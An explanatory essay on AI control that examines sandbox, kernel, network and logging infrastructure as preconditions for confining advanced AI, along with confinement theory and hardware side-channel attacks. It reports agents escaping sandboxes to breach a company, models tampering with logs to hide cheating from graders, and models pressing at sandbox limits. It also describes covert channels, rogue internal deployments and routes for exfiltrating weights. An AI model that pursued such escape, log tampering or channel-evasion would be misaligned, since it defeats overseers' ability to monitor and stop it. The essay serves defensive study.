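# Sandbox and infrastructure security as a precondition for controlling superhuman AI

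## What control of an AI assumes about the computers it runs on

AI control is the branch of AI safety research that develops measures to keep an AI from causing serious harm even if it is trying to. Alignment, by contrast, is the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Control researchers suppose that alignment may have failed without anyone noticing, and study what the developer can still do, such as reviewing the model's actions, blocking those that look dangerous, and withdrawing its access. These measures are unnecessary for a weak model, because the developer can argue that it is incapable of causing a catastrophe. *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, an essay from Redwood Research, a group that helped found the field, considers models for which that argument no longer works. Some developers think their models have already reached that point. According to OpenAI's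 *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during research it relies heavily on security and on the sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to limit what the program inside can reach.

A reviewer, whether a person or another program, doesn't observe an AI's actions directly but reads a record made by computers, and can stop an action only if a computer enforces the decision. Control therefore assumes that every consequential action passes through a monitored channel, a route by which an AI can affect the world and which its developers record and can block. It also assumes that the record is true. The first assumption can fail without an attack. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI admitted that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it thought riskiest and had not covered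 every run in which models used tools.

### One command and the layers beneath it

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can issue commands and read the results. Agents routinely install software this way. For example, an agent analysing data might write a one-line command to install a package it lacks. OpenAI ran its cybersecurity tests in a setting of this kind until July 2026, when agents under test escaped and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each run had its own container with a shell (a program that accepts typed commands), and engineers controlled the network boundary separately. Packages came from an internal mirror, a service between the containers and the public collections of software.

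The command starts in the **container**, a sandbox that shares the operating-system kernel of the machine beneath it, the host. *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, a post by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides the container stack into orchestration, runtime and kernel. These are, roughly, the software that decides which containers run where, the software that sets each one up, and the core of the operating system. The monitor's record is reliable only if the orchestration and runtime settings give the container no more access than its designers intended. AISI warns that overly permissive settings arise easily in improvised test set-ups and fast-moving prototypes. If a container has control over its host, the agent can start work elsewhere on the machine, and a recorder that watches only the container will miss that work even if its log of the container is accurate.

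The **kernel** decides what each process may read, write or connect to. It has to enforce those limits. It also has to report activity accurately, because much of the software that records activity on a machine gets its information from the kernel. An agent that controls the kernel can bypass the limits on every container on that host and falsify the information this software receives.

This is the reason to add a **hypervisor**, which separates a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel, from the host. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends using one to isolate the sandbox's kernel from the host's. The guidance addresses attacks by outsiders who plant instructions in material that a coding agent reads, but the same reasoning applies when the model itself is the adversary. If the agent compromises the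 virtual machine's kernel, the hypervisor and the processor below it must still confine the agent, and the developer needs sensors outside the virtual machine. Those sensors can register network traffic and disk writes, but they can't identify the file and process involved as a sensor inside could.

The sandbox must be able to reach the **package service**, which must itself be able to reach the outside. The service has to deliver the right package and do nothing else on a client's behalf. Otherwise, it could contact somewhere else while the log shows a routine request to an approved service. The agents got out in July mainly through flaws in this service. It must also distinguish between its clients. OpenAI had deliberately given many workloads the same credential, so every line of the service's log could be true without identifying which agent acted. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans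 to make training AI models safer* reports that the company now advises developers to test every service a model could touch during training by attacking it.

Such services also include some that the agent does not contact. SC Media's commentary *AI agents need boundaries they can't override* argues that the boundary has to include every system that can receive, trust or act on an agent's output. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, about the company's coding assistant, describes a case in which the agent changes a file it is allowed to change, and the change takes effect later, when another program outside the sandbox runs the file.

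If the mirror has to fetch the package from a public collection, the request goes through the **network filter**, which controls egress, the traffic leaving a protected environment. All egress must pass through the filter, and neither the agent nor any service it can reach may change the filter's rules. Otherwise, an empty log doesn't prove that nothing left. A single wrong setting can defeat this protection. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September 2026 a model in training reached the live internet through a misconfiguration of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. OpenAI now requires two independent layers of network isolation for risky code, one at the sandbox and one around the wider cluster of machines.

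Finally, the **log store** receives the record. It has to keep every entry unaltered and out of reach of any account that the agent can use or acquire. One measure in The Indian Express' account is write-once storage, which accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. When OpenAI reviewed the training and testing of the models involved in July, it found that they had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. None of the attempts it observed affected the logs that graders and monitors ultimately read, probably because the model's words and commands originate on the servers that run the model, outside the sandbox, so a compromised container leaves that part of the record intact. However, that part shows only what the model asked for, and the monitor needs the layers underneath to learn what a command did and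 to which machine.

Some routes, such as side channels and covert channels, bypass all of these checks. A side channel leaks information through a system's physical behaviour or timing rather than its intended output. A covert channel is a path not meant for communication that someone deliberately uses to send information. A log of commands and connections may contain no trace of either.

### The trusted computing base

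The trusted computing base in this example is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold, from the processor to the log store. "Trusted" here means that the guarantee depends on a component, whether or not that component deserves trust. The model is outside the base because the guarantee is meant to hold without any trust in the model.

Nibaldi (1979), in *Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, written at the American research organisation MITRE, used the term for all the access control mechanisms of an operating system. These included both a basic protection environment and the further services that users of a working system need. Package services are of this second kind. The official American definition, in NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)*, also includes hardware and firmware, and ties the whole to the enforcement of a security policy. A note in ATIS's *trusted computing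 base (TCB)*, a telecommunications glossary, is more useful here than either definition. According to the note, enforcement depends on whether the mechanisms are correct, whether they are protected, and whether their parameters are entered correctly. A kernel with a bug fails the first condition, and a filter whose rules the agent can edit fails the second. September's DNS error was in the parameters, so proving the filter's code correct would not have prevented it.

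There is no settled way to grade all this. *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar article by the chief executive of the software vendor Coder, describes a draft taxonomy from March 2026 that divides a sandbox into seven layers: compute isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, governance of individual actions, and audit. The taxonomy scores the strength of each layer from 0 to 4, where 0 means no enforcement and 1 means a rule that the confined process can ignore. The better-known security levels from RAND, an American research institute, grade protection against model theft, from SL1 for amateur attackers to SL5 for the most capable states. The article argues that a properly configured sandbox would have changed the course of the July incident. That may be right, but it means that control also depends on configuring the sandbox correctly.

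### A bound on the risk

How much does the infrastructure matter beside the quality of the monitoring? Say that the infrastructure holds if every consequential action passes through a monitored channel and the record is true, and that otherwise it fails. Let harm be something on the scale of "severe harm" in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities: death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. An escape is then not a harm in itself, though it may lead to one. By the ordinary rules of probability,

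P(harm) = P(harm | holds) × P(holds) + P(harm | fails) × P(fails).

No probability exceeds 1, so replacing P(holds) and P(harm | fails) by 1 can only raise the right-hand side. This gives

**P(harm) ≤ P(harm | infrastructure holds) + P(infrastructure fails).**

Suppose, for illustration, that the infrastructure fails 5% of the time and that the chance of harm while it holds is 1%. The upper bound on the total chance of harm is then 6%. If researchers improve the monitoring tenfold, the 1% becomes 0.1%, but the bound only falls to 5.1%. Nearly all of the risk that the developer cannot exclude now lies in the infrastructure, and better monitoring of the same channels will not remove it.

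The bound can be well above the actual risk, because it counts every failure as a catastrophe. If only one failure in ten led to harm, the same improvement in monitoring would cut the actual risk from 1.45% to about 0.6%, a worthwhile reduction. The risk therefore depends heavily on what happens after a failure. Business Today reports that OpenAI replayed the records of July through its newer monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about half an hour after the agents had left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing its own system on an incident it already knew about, and the result depends on the records having survived the escape. Still, it suggests that monitoring can keep working after a sandbox breach.

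The 5% should be trusted less than the arithmetic implies, because the cause of failure may be a model looking for a weakness rather than chance, and repeated attempts make failure more likely. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) observes that earlier models would stop and return to the user when they met the limits of a sandbox, whereas a newer one often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside it. If each attempt independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the probability of at least one success in a thousand attempts would be about 9.5%.

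Overlapping barriers can make escape less likely. Suppose an agent has to get through two barriers, each of which fails 5% of the time. Both fail together 0.25% of the time if the failures are independent, but 5% of the time if one weakness opens both. OpenAI therefore aims to prevent a single compromise of a workload or supporting service from giving access to the internet. However, independence is hard to establish when several barriers rely on the same administrators, credentials and kernel version.

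Redwood Research reaches much the same division through a different argument. It proposes that developers of dangerous models make a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Developers would argue first that the AI will not directly cause a catastrophe while the safety measures are in place, and second that no "rogue deployment", meaning a deployment without those measures, will occur. Redwood thinks it is a mistake in AI control to leave rogue deployments to the security department, as people tend to do, because a scheming model's best strategy for causing a catastrophe quite likely involves one.

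### Three failures

The way infrastructure fails affects what a developer can do next. In the mildest failure, the model reaches an outside system by a route nobody monitors or blocks. The model is still running on the developer's machines, so the developer can halt it but can't undo what it has done elsewhere.

Exfiltration is the unauthorized copying of data out of a protected environment. The concern here is the copying of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who has the weights can train away the model's safety behaviour. They can also run the model on hardware the developer does not control, so halting the original would not stop the copy.

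An AI could also run an unmonitored copy of itself inside the developer's own data centre, a threat that Redwood Research calls a rogue internal deployment and considers underrated. The copy needs no breach of the outer boundary because the weights and processors are already inside. Monitoring is usually tied to the software the company uses to run its models, and an agent doing AI development on a machine that holds its own weights may be able to start another instance without that software. Redwood guesses that twenty lines of simple code could be enough. No large file leaves the data centre, so an egress filter or upload limit would not detect the copy. A rogue employee could also start one, as could an outside hacker who had broken in but could not get the weights out.

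Redwood is fairly optimistic about stopping exfiltration, since weights are bulky and a developer can cap uploads, but less optimistic about stopping internal copies. The developer knows where internal copies are and can, at worst, shut the data centre down. However, Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* argues that an internal copy can be substantially worse than a stolen one, because it may have far more computing power and can interfere with important work inside the company. Redwood considers even a small internal copy dangerous, since ten processors for an hour would allow thousands of unrestricted actions in search of a more lasting foothold. How likely any of this is depends on what access the agents need for their work, and differs greatly between an agent with direct access to the weights and one that can only send questions to a model and read the answers. For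 this failure, the trusted computing base includes the accounts and permissions that decide who may load the weights and start a job, which the package installation did not involve.

### What superhuman skill would change

Superhuman cyber skill here means the ability to find and combine flaws that the best human teams would miss. Speed alone does not qualify, because a system's owners will have fixed the flaws that a good red team (people or models who attack a system to find its weaknesses) has already found. The danger comes from zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to those who could fix them when someone finds or uses them, and from combinations of weaknesses. OpenAI notes that agents can join vulnerabilities, credentials and permissions into attack paths that may not be apparent when people assess each weakness separately. Thirty minor weaknesses, each harmless alone, make 435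 pairs and 4,060 triples, and an evaluator who scores a sandbox layer by layer examines none of these combinations.

A red team's failure to find a way out is therefore weak evidence about whether a more skilled model could find one. EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* quotes OpenAI's standard that the boundary must hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it". It also reports that OpenAI's tests of its research infrastructure found misconfigurations and previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI has not shown whether the best human team would have missed them, but it expects models to drive most security work soon, including defence against other models. A developer who relies on such a model to estimate P(infrastructure fails) will also need some reason to believe that the model reports the flaws it finds.

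## What theory proves about confining a program

Computer scientists asked how to confine an untrusted program long before anyone proposed confining an AI. The standard statement of the problem is Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). It considers a customer who must give private data to a service that somebody else wrote. If the service does its job badly, the customer can point to the wrong answers and complain. If it passes the data to the service's owner, the customer will generally see no sign of it. The **confinement problem** is how to run such a program so that it cannot transmit information to any program except its caller. Lampson wanted a method that works for any program, however badly it behaves, even if some honest programs then stop working.

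In AI control, the customer corresponds to the developer, the service to the model, and the owner outside to any machine, person or other copy of the model that the model might try to reach.

Lampson listed the leaks he could think of. A service can store the data in its own memory until its owner next calls it, write the data to a file, or send a message. It can encode the data in the bill, which the owner has to see. It can signal another program by holding a file open or releasing it, since the other program can detect whether the file is locked. It can also vary how much it computes, which changes the speed of the machine in a way any other program can observe. He sorted these routes into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels such as the load on the machine. Storage is fairly easy to block once the designer has found it all, but Lampson doubted that anyone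 could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

Lampson's first rule was total isolation, under which a confined program keeps no memory between runs and calls no other program. This is sufficient but impractical, since even a request to the operating system counts as a call. A weaker rule lets the program call others if each is either confined too or trusted not to leak. The package service in OpenAI's July incident met neither condition, because it could reach the internet and had flaws that made it untrustworthy. For the legitimate and covert channels, Lampson required that the caller determine everything the program puts into them, for instance by fixing the bill in advance. The operating system then has to enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating pointless disk activity. Because this may be inefficient, he mentioned the less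 wasteful option of accepting some leakage and limiting its rate.

Two of these conditions fit AI agents badly. Many agents keep notes between sessions, so they are not memoryless. More importantly, Lampson's rules don't limit what the program may send to its caller, the person who runs it, so they don't protect a developer from a persuasive falsehood or from harmful code that the developer accepts and runs elsewhere.

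### Noninterference

A list of channels omits any that its author did not think of. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, replaced the list with a condition on what users can see. One group of users is **noninterfering** with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can see. A "user" may be a person or a running program.

They described a computer as a state machine. It has a set of users, a set of states and a set of commands. One function gives the next state after a user issues a command, and another gives the output that each user sees in each state. To test whether group G interferes with an observer u, take any history of commands w and note what u sees at the end. Then delete from the history every command that a member of G issued, run the remainder from the same starting state, and look again. G does not interfere with u if,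 for every possible history,

output to u after w = output to u after w with G's commands deleted.

Suppose a model and an outsider share a machine with a 10-gigabyte disk. The model writes a 1-gigabyte file that the outsider cannot access. The outsider asks how much space is free and gets the answer 9 gigabytes. Without the model's command, the answer would have been 10. The model therefore interferes with the outsider, and could signal to him by filling and emptying the disk. Now suppose the system gives each of them 5 gigabytes and reports to each only the free space in their own half. The outsider then gets the same answer whatever commands the model has issued. The definition covers free disk space even if nobody has thought of it as a channel.

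However, the definition covers only the information in the output function. Goguen and Meseguer assumed that this function contains everything the system tells its users, and set aside whatever users might learn in other ways. Suppose the answer "5" arrives in one millisecond when the model is idle and in three when it is busy. The outsider can tell whether the model is busy by timing the answer, yet a description of the machine that omits timing still satisfies the equation.

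The condition can also be too strict. Lecture slides from Purdue University give the example of a stream cipher, a method of encryption. An observer sees encrypted traffic that changes with the secret message, which violates the condition, but learns nothing useful from it without the key.

Complete noninterference between a model and the outside world would make the model useless. A developer instead wants a policy that lets the model affect the monitor and the monitor affect the outside world, but doesn't let the model affect the outside world by any other route. Goguen and Meseguer's framework allows this because it doesn't assume that if A may influence B and B may influence C, then A may influence C directly. Such a policy precisely states the assumption that the channel is monitored. In a system that satisfies it, everything the model sends out passes through the monitor, though the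 monitor may still judge it wrongly.

### How much a covert channel can carry

Where a designer cannot remove a covert channel, information theory can at least limit what passes through it. Course notes from UNC, the University of North Carolina, describe a program that computes for a fixed interval to send a 1 and sleeps for the same interval to send a 0, while an accomplice watches the load on the machine. Other programs disturb the load, so the accomplice sometimes misreads a symbol. Suppose that he misreads each symbol with probability p, independently of the others, and that zeros and ones are equally affected. The **capacity** of the channel, the highest rate at which information can get through reliably, is then

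C = 1 − H(p) bits per use, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H(p) is the uncertainty that remains about each bit after the accomplice reads it. For p = 0.1 it is about 0.47, so C ≈ 0.53 bits per use. At 100 uses a second, the channel can carry about 53 bits a second, or about 570 kilobytes a day.

This limit holds for every possible code, so even a sender with superhuman skill at encoding cannot exceed it. But p and the number of uses per second depend on the machine and the receiver, and the designer can get them wrong. A more sensitive receiver lowers p. A sender who can produce four distinguishable levels of load instead of two can carry up to two bits per use. Each additional channel the designer missed adds its own capacity.

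Whether a leak of 570 kilobytes a day matters depends on what is leaking. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would take nearly 4,800 years to leak, while a 256-bit encryption key would take about five seconds.

A defender can add noise to the channel, for instance by running random jobs, but the sender can compensate by repeating each bit. If the sender transmits each bit three times and the accomplice takes the majority, the error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%. Better codes need less repetition. The table gives the best that any code could achieve when the channel is used 100 times a second.

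| Symbols misread | Capacity per use | Data per day | Time to send a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 570 kilobytes | 5 seconds |
| 40% | 0.029 bits | 31 kilobytes | 1.5 minutes |
| 49% | 0.00029 bits | 310 bytes | 2.5 hours |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | never |

The capacity is zero only when what the accomplice observes is statistically independent of what the sender does. Random noise makes a busy machine harder to distinguish from an idle one, but a small difference in the averages remains, and the accomplice can detect it by watching for longer. Lampson had already observed that, with a suitable code, a program can send information through any nonzero effect it has on the system, however small. To reduce the capacity to zero, the designer has to remove the dependence, for example by giving every program fixed slices of time and leaving the hardware idle when a program doesn't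 use its slice.

### A kernel with a proof

Showing that a real operating system provides confinement is a separate task from defining it. The best example is **seL4**, a microkernel. A microkernel keeps only the most basic functions, such as separating programs and passing messages between them, and leaves files, networking and device drivers to ordinary programs. seL4 has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, while mainstream operating systems have tens of millions (Heiser, 2026, *seL4*).

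Its developers finished the central proof in July 2009. It shows that the kernel's C code does exactly what a formal specification describes. The proof covered 8,500 lines of C and required 200,000 lines of computer-checked proof script and 11 person-years of work. Further proofs show that the specification enforces integrity (a program cannot change data without authorization), availability (it cannot take resources from others) and confidentiality (it cannot obtain information without permission). These properties also hold for the code, because it matches the specification. For some processors, a separate tool also checks the compiled program against the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

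The confidentiality result is a version of noninterference. Slides from NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre where much of this work took place, present it as a theorem about 8,830 lines of C. The theorem allows influence to pass through an intermediary even where it may not pass directly, as a monitored channel requires.

The record since then supports the proofs. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code. In the same period, seL4's developers found small defects in every class of code that the proofs leave out. This comparison is more informative than the clean record alone, because the same people wrote both kinds of code and the same users ran them. Heiser also mentions that DARPA, the American military's research agency, invited participants at a 2021 hacking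 conference to take over a drone protected by seL4, and none succeeded. That is weaker evidence, because a conference lasts a few days and the attackers were human.

The theorem depends on assumptions, which the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out:

- About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on ARM processors are correct.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
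- About 1,200 lines of boot code have loaded the kernel properly.
- Devices that can read and write memory without going through the processor are absent or behave themselves.
- For confidentiality only, the model of the hardware includes every channel through which information can flow.

The Foundation states that the last assumption is false. The proof covers storage channels inside the kernel but not timing channels, because, as *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains, the verification has no concept of time. Researchers have built an experimental version of the kernel that clears or separates shared hardware when it switches between programs. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) describes work to extend the existing proofs to this protection, which Heiser still considers in progress.

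Why can't a better proof remove the assumptions altogether? A proof about a computer has the form "if the machine behaves like this model, then this property holds". Mathematicians can check the step from the model to the property. They can't check by mathematics that the silicon behaves like the model, because that is a claim about a physical object, and someone has to test it. More proof can push the boundary down, from C code to binary code to a description of the circuits, but some lowest layer always remains. Heiser's example is Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads the same memory so intensively that neighbouring bits change. If a program can do that, he writes, "all bets are off". The kernel's code is still correct, but it is no longer running on the machine that the proof describes. (Laboratories have measured such attacks, as the next section relates.)

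Nobody can prove that a specification contains everything its users expect, because expectations are informal. The system's owner also has to configure the kernel properly. The integrity theorem holds only if the owner has not given isolated programs write access to each other. On some configurations, a tool that comes with seL4 provably sets up permissions correctly from a written description.

The more serious difficulty for a company that runs AI models is that the proofs do not cover its machines. They apply to a single processor core, whereas servers have many. They also exclude devices that read and write memory directly, as AI accelerators normally do. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* adds that no verified version accounts for the hardware that limits which memory a device can reach. Nor do the proofs cover the virtualization features of x86 processors, the kind in most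 servers. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) describes a flaw in the unverified virtualization code that could let a program crash the kernel and had been present since version 4.0.0.

The gap is narrowing. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that in 2026 engineers completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors, and that a company called Neutrality is building a platform on seL4 to isolate cloud customers from each other with a mathematical proof. According to the same page, the AI company Anthropic reported a number of the issues fixed in version 17.0.0, all of them in parts that the proofs do not cover, where an attacker would also look.

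Extending the proofs to software that runs on top of the kernel is harder. Heiser estimates that verification effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as large would take about a hundred times the work, unless the system's designers can split it into independent parts. Proofs are getting easier to write, but for now a package service or a network filter will probably run without one. A verified kernel alone would not have stopped the escape in July. It could have kept the package service within its permissions, but those permissions had to include internet access.

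### Is containment impossible?

The seL4 proofs suggest that confinement is difficult but achievable on a machine that matches the model used in the proofs. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021, however, argues that the limits of computation make containing a superintelligence impossible in principle.

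They start from the **halting problem**. Some programs finish and others run for ever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no single procedure can tell, for every program and every input, which of the two will happen. Alfonseca and colleagues reduce this problem to the problem of predicting harm:

1. Suppose that a procedure called Harm could always tell correctly whether a given program, run on a given input, will harm people.
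2. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program that first runs T on I and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if and only if T halts.
4. Harm could therefore be used to solve the halting problem. Since nothing can solve it, Harm cannot exist.

They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and allows it to act otherwise. They conclude that no program can carry out such a strategy, because the strategy needs the procedure Harm.

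The reduction is valid, but it proves less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that no single procedure can give the right answer for every program. It does not rule out a proof about a particular program, let alone a machine that confines any program regardless of what it computes. For example, a computer could run any program for an hour with no connection to anything, then erase its memory. Nobody can tell in general what the programs will compute, but none of them can send anything out if the hardware is as described. Alfonseca and colleagues rely on this kind of isolation themselves. Step 3 works only if running T is harmless, which they justify by pointing out that a Turing machine is isolated from the external world.

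Lampson pointed out in 1973 that confinement is a constraint imposed on a program when it runs, not a property of the program. The seL4 proofs likewise hold for any applications that run on the kernel, including malicious ones, so nobody has to predict what those applications will do. Engineers can build one system that has a security proof and reject designs for which nobody can find one, so they don't need a method for deciding whether an arbitrary system is secure.

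The definition also requires that the control strategy never block a harmless action. Without this requirement, the impossibility result no longer holds, because a strategy that blocks everything is safe and trivial to compute. Computability theory does not establish how many useful actions a developer can permit while keeping the guarantee, which is the practical question.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains, whereas a machine that could help with epidemics or poverty needs powerful sensors and takes the state of the world as its input. This objection doesn't apply to verified sandboxes, which require verifying the kernel, not the AI. It has more force against monitoring, because once people act on a model's answers, somebody has to judge whether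 those answers are harmful, and no perfect general method of judging exists. In terms of the bound in the previous section, undecidability limits how far monitoring can reduce P(harm | infrastructure holds) but has little bearing on P(infrastructure fails). Even for monitoring, undecidability doesn't establish how often errors will occur. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that people use their phones every day without proof that an app will not start a war, and they leave open whether the same practical safety would extend to a superintelligence.

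### Building for it anyway

Some doubts about confinement do not rest on computability. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, applied Lampson's question to superintelligent AI in an earlier paper on what he called the AI confinement problem. He proposed a protocol for a more secure environment, but hoped only that it might delay the harm. His *On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues more broadly that people cannot fully control an advanced AI by any means. According to Alfonseca and colleagues, the philosopher Nick Bostrom holds that safety cannot be fully guaranteed if there is even a minimal channel of communication.

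These doubts are compatible with the seL4 proofs, which do not cover timing or what a program tells the person who asked. A single channel that the model of the machine omits is enough to support the sceptics, so a builder has to close or limit every channel. But the sceptics tend to treat any leak as a defeat, even though a channel that would need thousands of years to carry a model's weights does not defeat a sandbox meant to keep the weights in. The disagreement depends on which channels real machines have and how fast they are, both of which can be measured.

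*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) is the most detailed proposal for such a machine. It describes a hypervisor for AI models that might be trying to escape. An ordinary hypervisor runs on the same processor cores as the programs it confines, so each leaves traces in shared caches and other circuits that the other can detect by timing. Guillotine runs the model and the hypervisor on separate cores with separate memory. No wires connect the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory, so no software error can give the model access to it. The hypervisor can pause the model, read and change its memory, run it one step at a time, or cut its power. The model cannot create new executable code on its own cores. To use a network, a disk or even a graphics processor, it has to leave a request in a small shared area of memory, where the hypervisor inspects it before acting.

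Physical controls outside the chip provide six levels of isolation. At the first level, the model runs normally. At the second it runs with restrictions or extra logging, and at the third it loses all its connections but stays switched on for study. At the fourth, the operators cut the power and disconnect the cables. At the fifth they damage the cables, so that someone has to replace them by hand, and at the sixth they destroy the installation, for instance by fire or flooding. Seven administrators share control. It takes three of them to tighten the isolation and five to relax it, so a model that has won over one or two of them gains little.

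Mickens and colleagues present no prototype and no measurements. Several ingredients exist in other products, and the paper cites verified kernels such as seL4, Apple's hardware protection against new executable code, and security modules that require several people to approve an action. The parts that distinguish Guillotine, the divided processor and the hypervisor written for it, exist in the paper only as a design. The slowdown they would cause is therefore unknown, and could be large, because most of a model's computation runs on graphics processors and every request to them would pass through the hypervisor.

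The design has gaps even in theory. It covers a trained model in deployment, whereas the model that reached the internet in September was still in training. It also confines only the computer that runs the model, but an agent's commands usually run on other machines, as they did in July, and those would need their own sandbox. The component that decides whether the model is misbehaving is a "black box" inside the trusted computing base, so the difficulty that Alfonseca and colleagues identified applies to it too. If that component misses an attack, the model stays at the lowest level of isolation.

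Separate cores remove many timing channels because the circuits that carried them are no longer shared. But the model can still time the replies to its requests, and unless the hypervisor answers on a fixed schedule, the delay may depend on what else the hypervisor is doing. How much a model could learn from that delay has to be measured on a working chip.

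## Laboratory attacks on hardware isolation

Researchers have measured leaks of this kind on ordinary chips for years. In some experiments, a program read data across a boundary that the operating system was enforcing correctly. This is possible because a processor's specification fixes what each instruction computes, but not how long it takes, how much current it draws or how it disturbs neighbouring memory cells. These effects occur in caches (small, fast memories for recently used data), the branch predictor (a circuit that guesses which instructions come next), the memory chips and the power supply, all of which programs on the same machine share.

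Suppose a host reads one of two memory locations, depending on whether a bit of a secret key is 0 or 1. The processor copies that location into the cache and, to make room, evicts data belonging to a guest (a virtual machine running on the host). The guest can't read the host's memory, but it can time reads of its own data, and the slow read shows which location the host used. Neither program has broken an access rule, and a proof that ignores timing, like the one for seL4, would still hold.

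### Guesses that leave traces

A modern processor predicts which way a program will branch, runs ahead, and discards the results if the prediction was wrong. This **speculative execution** changes the cache even when the results are discarded. Spectre, an attack that researchers disclosed in 2018, exploits those changes. The attacker influences the prediction so that the processor briefly handles data the victim program would never have touched, then recovers the data by timing the cache. Manufacturers have released partial fixes, but researchers keep finding gaps in them. Privacy Guides' *Spectre is Back* (2026) reports a way around the latest fixes on both AMD and Intel processors.

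VMScape, an attack published by a group at ETH Zurich in September 2025, crosses from a guest virtual machine to its host. According to the abstract in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)*, existing protections stopped a guest from steering the host's branch predictions in the most obvious case, but did not cover ordinary programs running on the host. One such program is QEMU, which provides a virtual machine with its simulated disk and other devices. The group ran a malicious guest on an AMD Zen 4 machine with an unmodified copy of QEMU. The guest read QEMU's memory, which contained a disk encryption key, at 32 bytes a second. SC Media gives an accuracy of 98.7% and a success rate of 43%. Finding the key took much longer than reading it, and SecurityWeek's *VMScape* puts the total at 1,092 seconds, about 18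 minutes.

To fix this, the Linux kernel now tracks whether a processor has run a guest and, if it has, clears the branch predictor before a program like QEMU runs next (*VMSCAPE*, Linux kernel documentation). The Zurich group found that this slows the system only slightly in common use. Processors that run two threads on one core at the same time need a further setting for complete protection.

Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, in *Rain*, tested a speculative execution attack on commercial clouds, with the permission of Google and Amazon. They rented virtual machines through ordinary accounts and received no inside information about the hosts. Their attack combined an Intel flaw known since January 2018 with a fragment of hypervisor code that is harmless by itself. On Google's cloud, it extracted the private key of a web server in another virtual machine in an average of 15 hours. On Amazon's,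 it obtained only non-sensitive data about the host, because Amazon had removed other customers' memory from the hypervisor's address space, so speculative execution in the hypervisor couldn't load it.

According to *Vulnerability Disclosure Report* (Hertogh, Raymakers and colleagues, 2025), the attack leaked about one byte a second, with roughly half the bytes wrong on Google's machines. It still recovered a completely correct key by checking its results as it went along. Linux has since removed the code fragment, Google has added a deeper form of isolation, and newer Intel chips have a hardware fix. Hertogh and colleagues warn that removing such fragments one by one guarantees nothing, because programmers constantly add new ones to critical software.

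### Flipping bits in memory

Rowhammer lets an attacker corrupt data in memory, whereas Spectre lets an attacker read it. A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. If a program activates one row enough times in quick succession, charge leaks from cells in the neighboring rows until a bit flips. Researchers discovered the effect in ordinary computer memory more than a decade ago and used it to take over operating systems. The most useful target for an attacker is a page table, which records the physical memory that a program's addresses refer to. If a flipped bit makes an entry point to memory that isn't the program's own, the program can access that memory without the kernel's permission.

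*GPUHammer* (2025) extended the Rowhammer attack to a discrete graphics processor (GPU), the NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. The attack caused about two bit flips in each bank of memory, which was enough to damage the accuracy of machine-learning models stored there but not to take over the machine.

Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, did take full administrative control of the host, starting from an ordinary GPU program without special privileges on the same type of card. The program corrupted a page table to gain access to all of the card's memory, from which it could copy the weights of a running language model. It then attacked the host through the card's driver. The host's IOMMU, the hardware that limits which memory a device can reach, worked as designed, but the card has to share some memory with its driver, and the driver used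 values from that memory without checking them.

An agent that does AI research often has permission to run its own GPU code, so it already has the access this attack requires. In the experiment, Lin and colleagues changed a single instruction in a math library on the card, and the accuracy of five image classifiers fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, with little change in speed. A monitor that shares a card with the agent's code could be vulnerable to the same kind of tampering.

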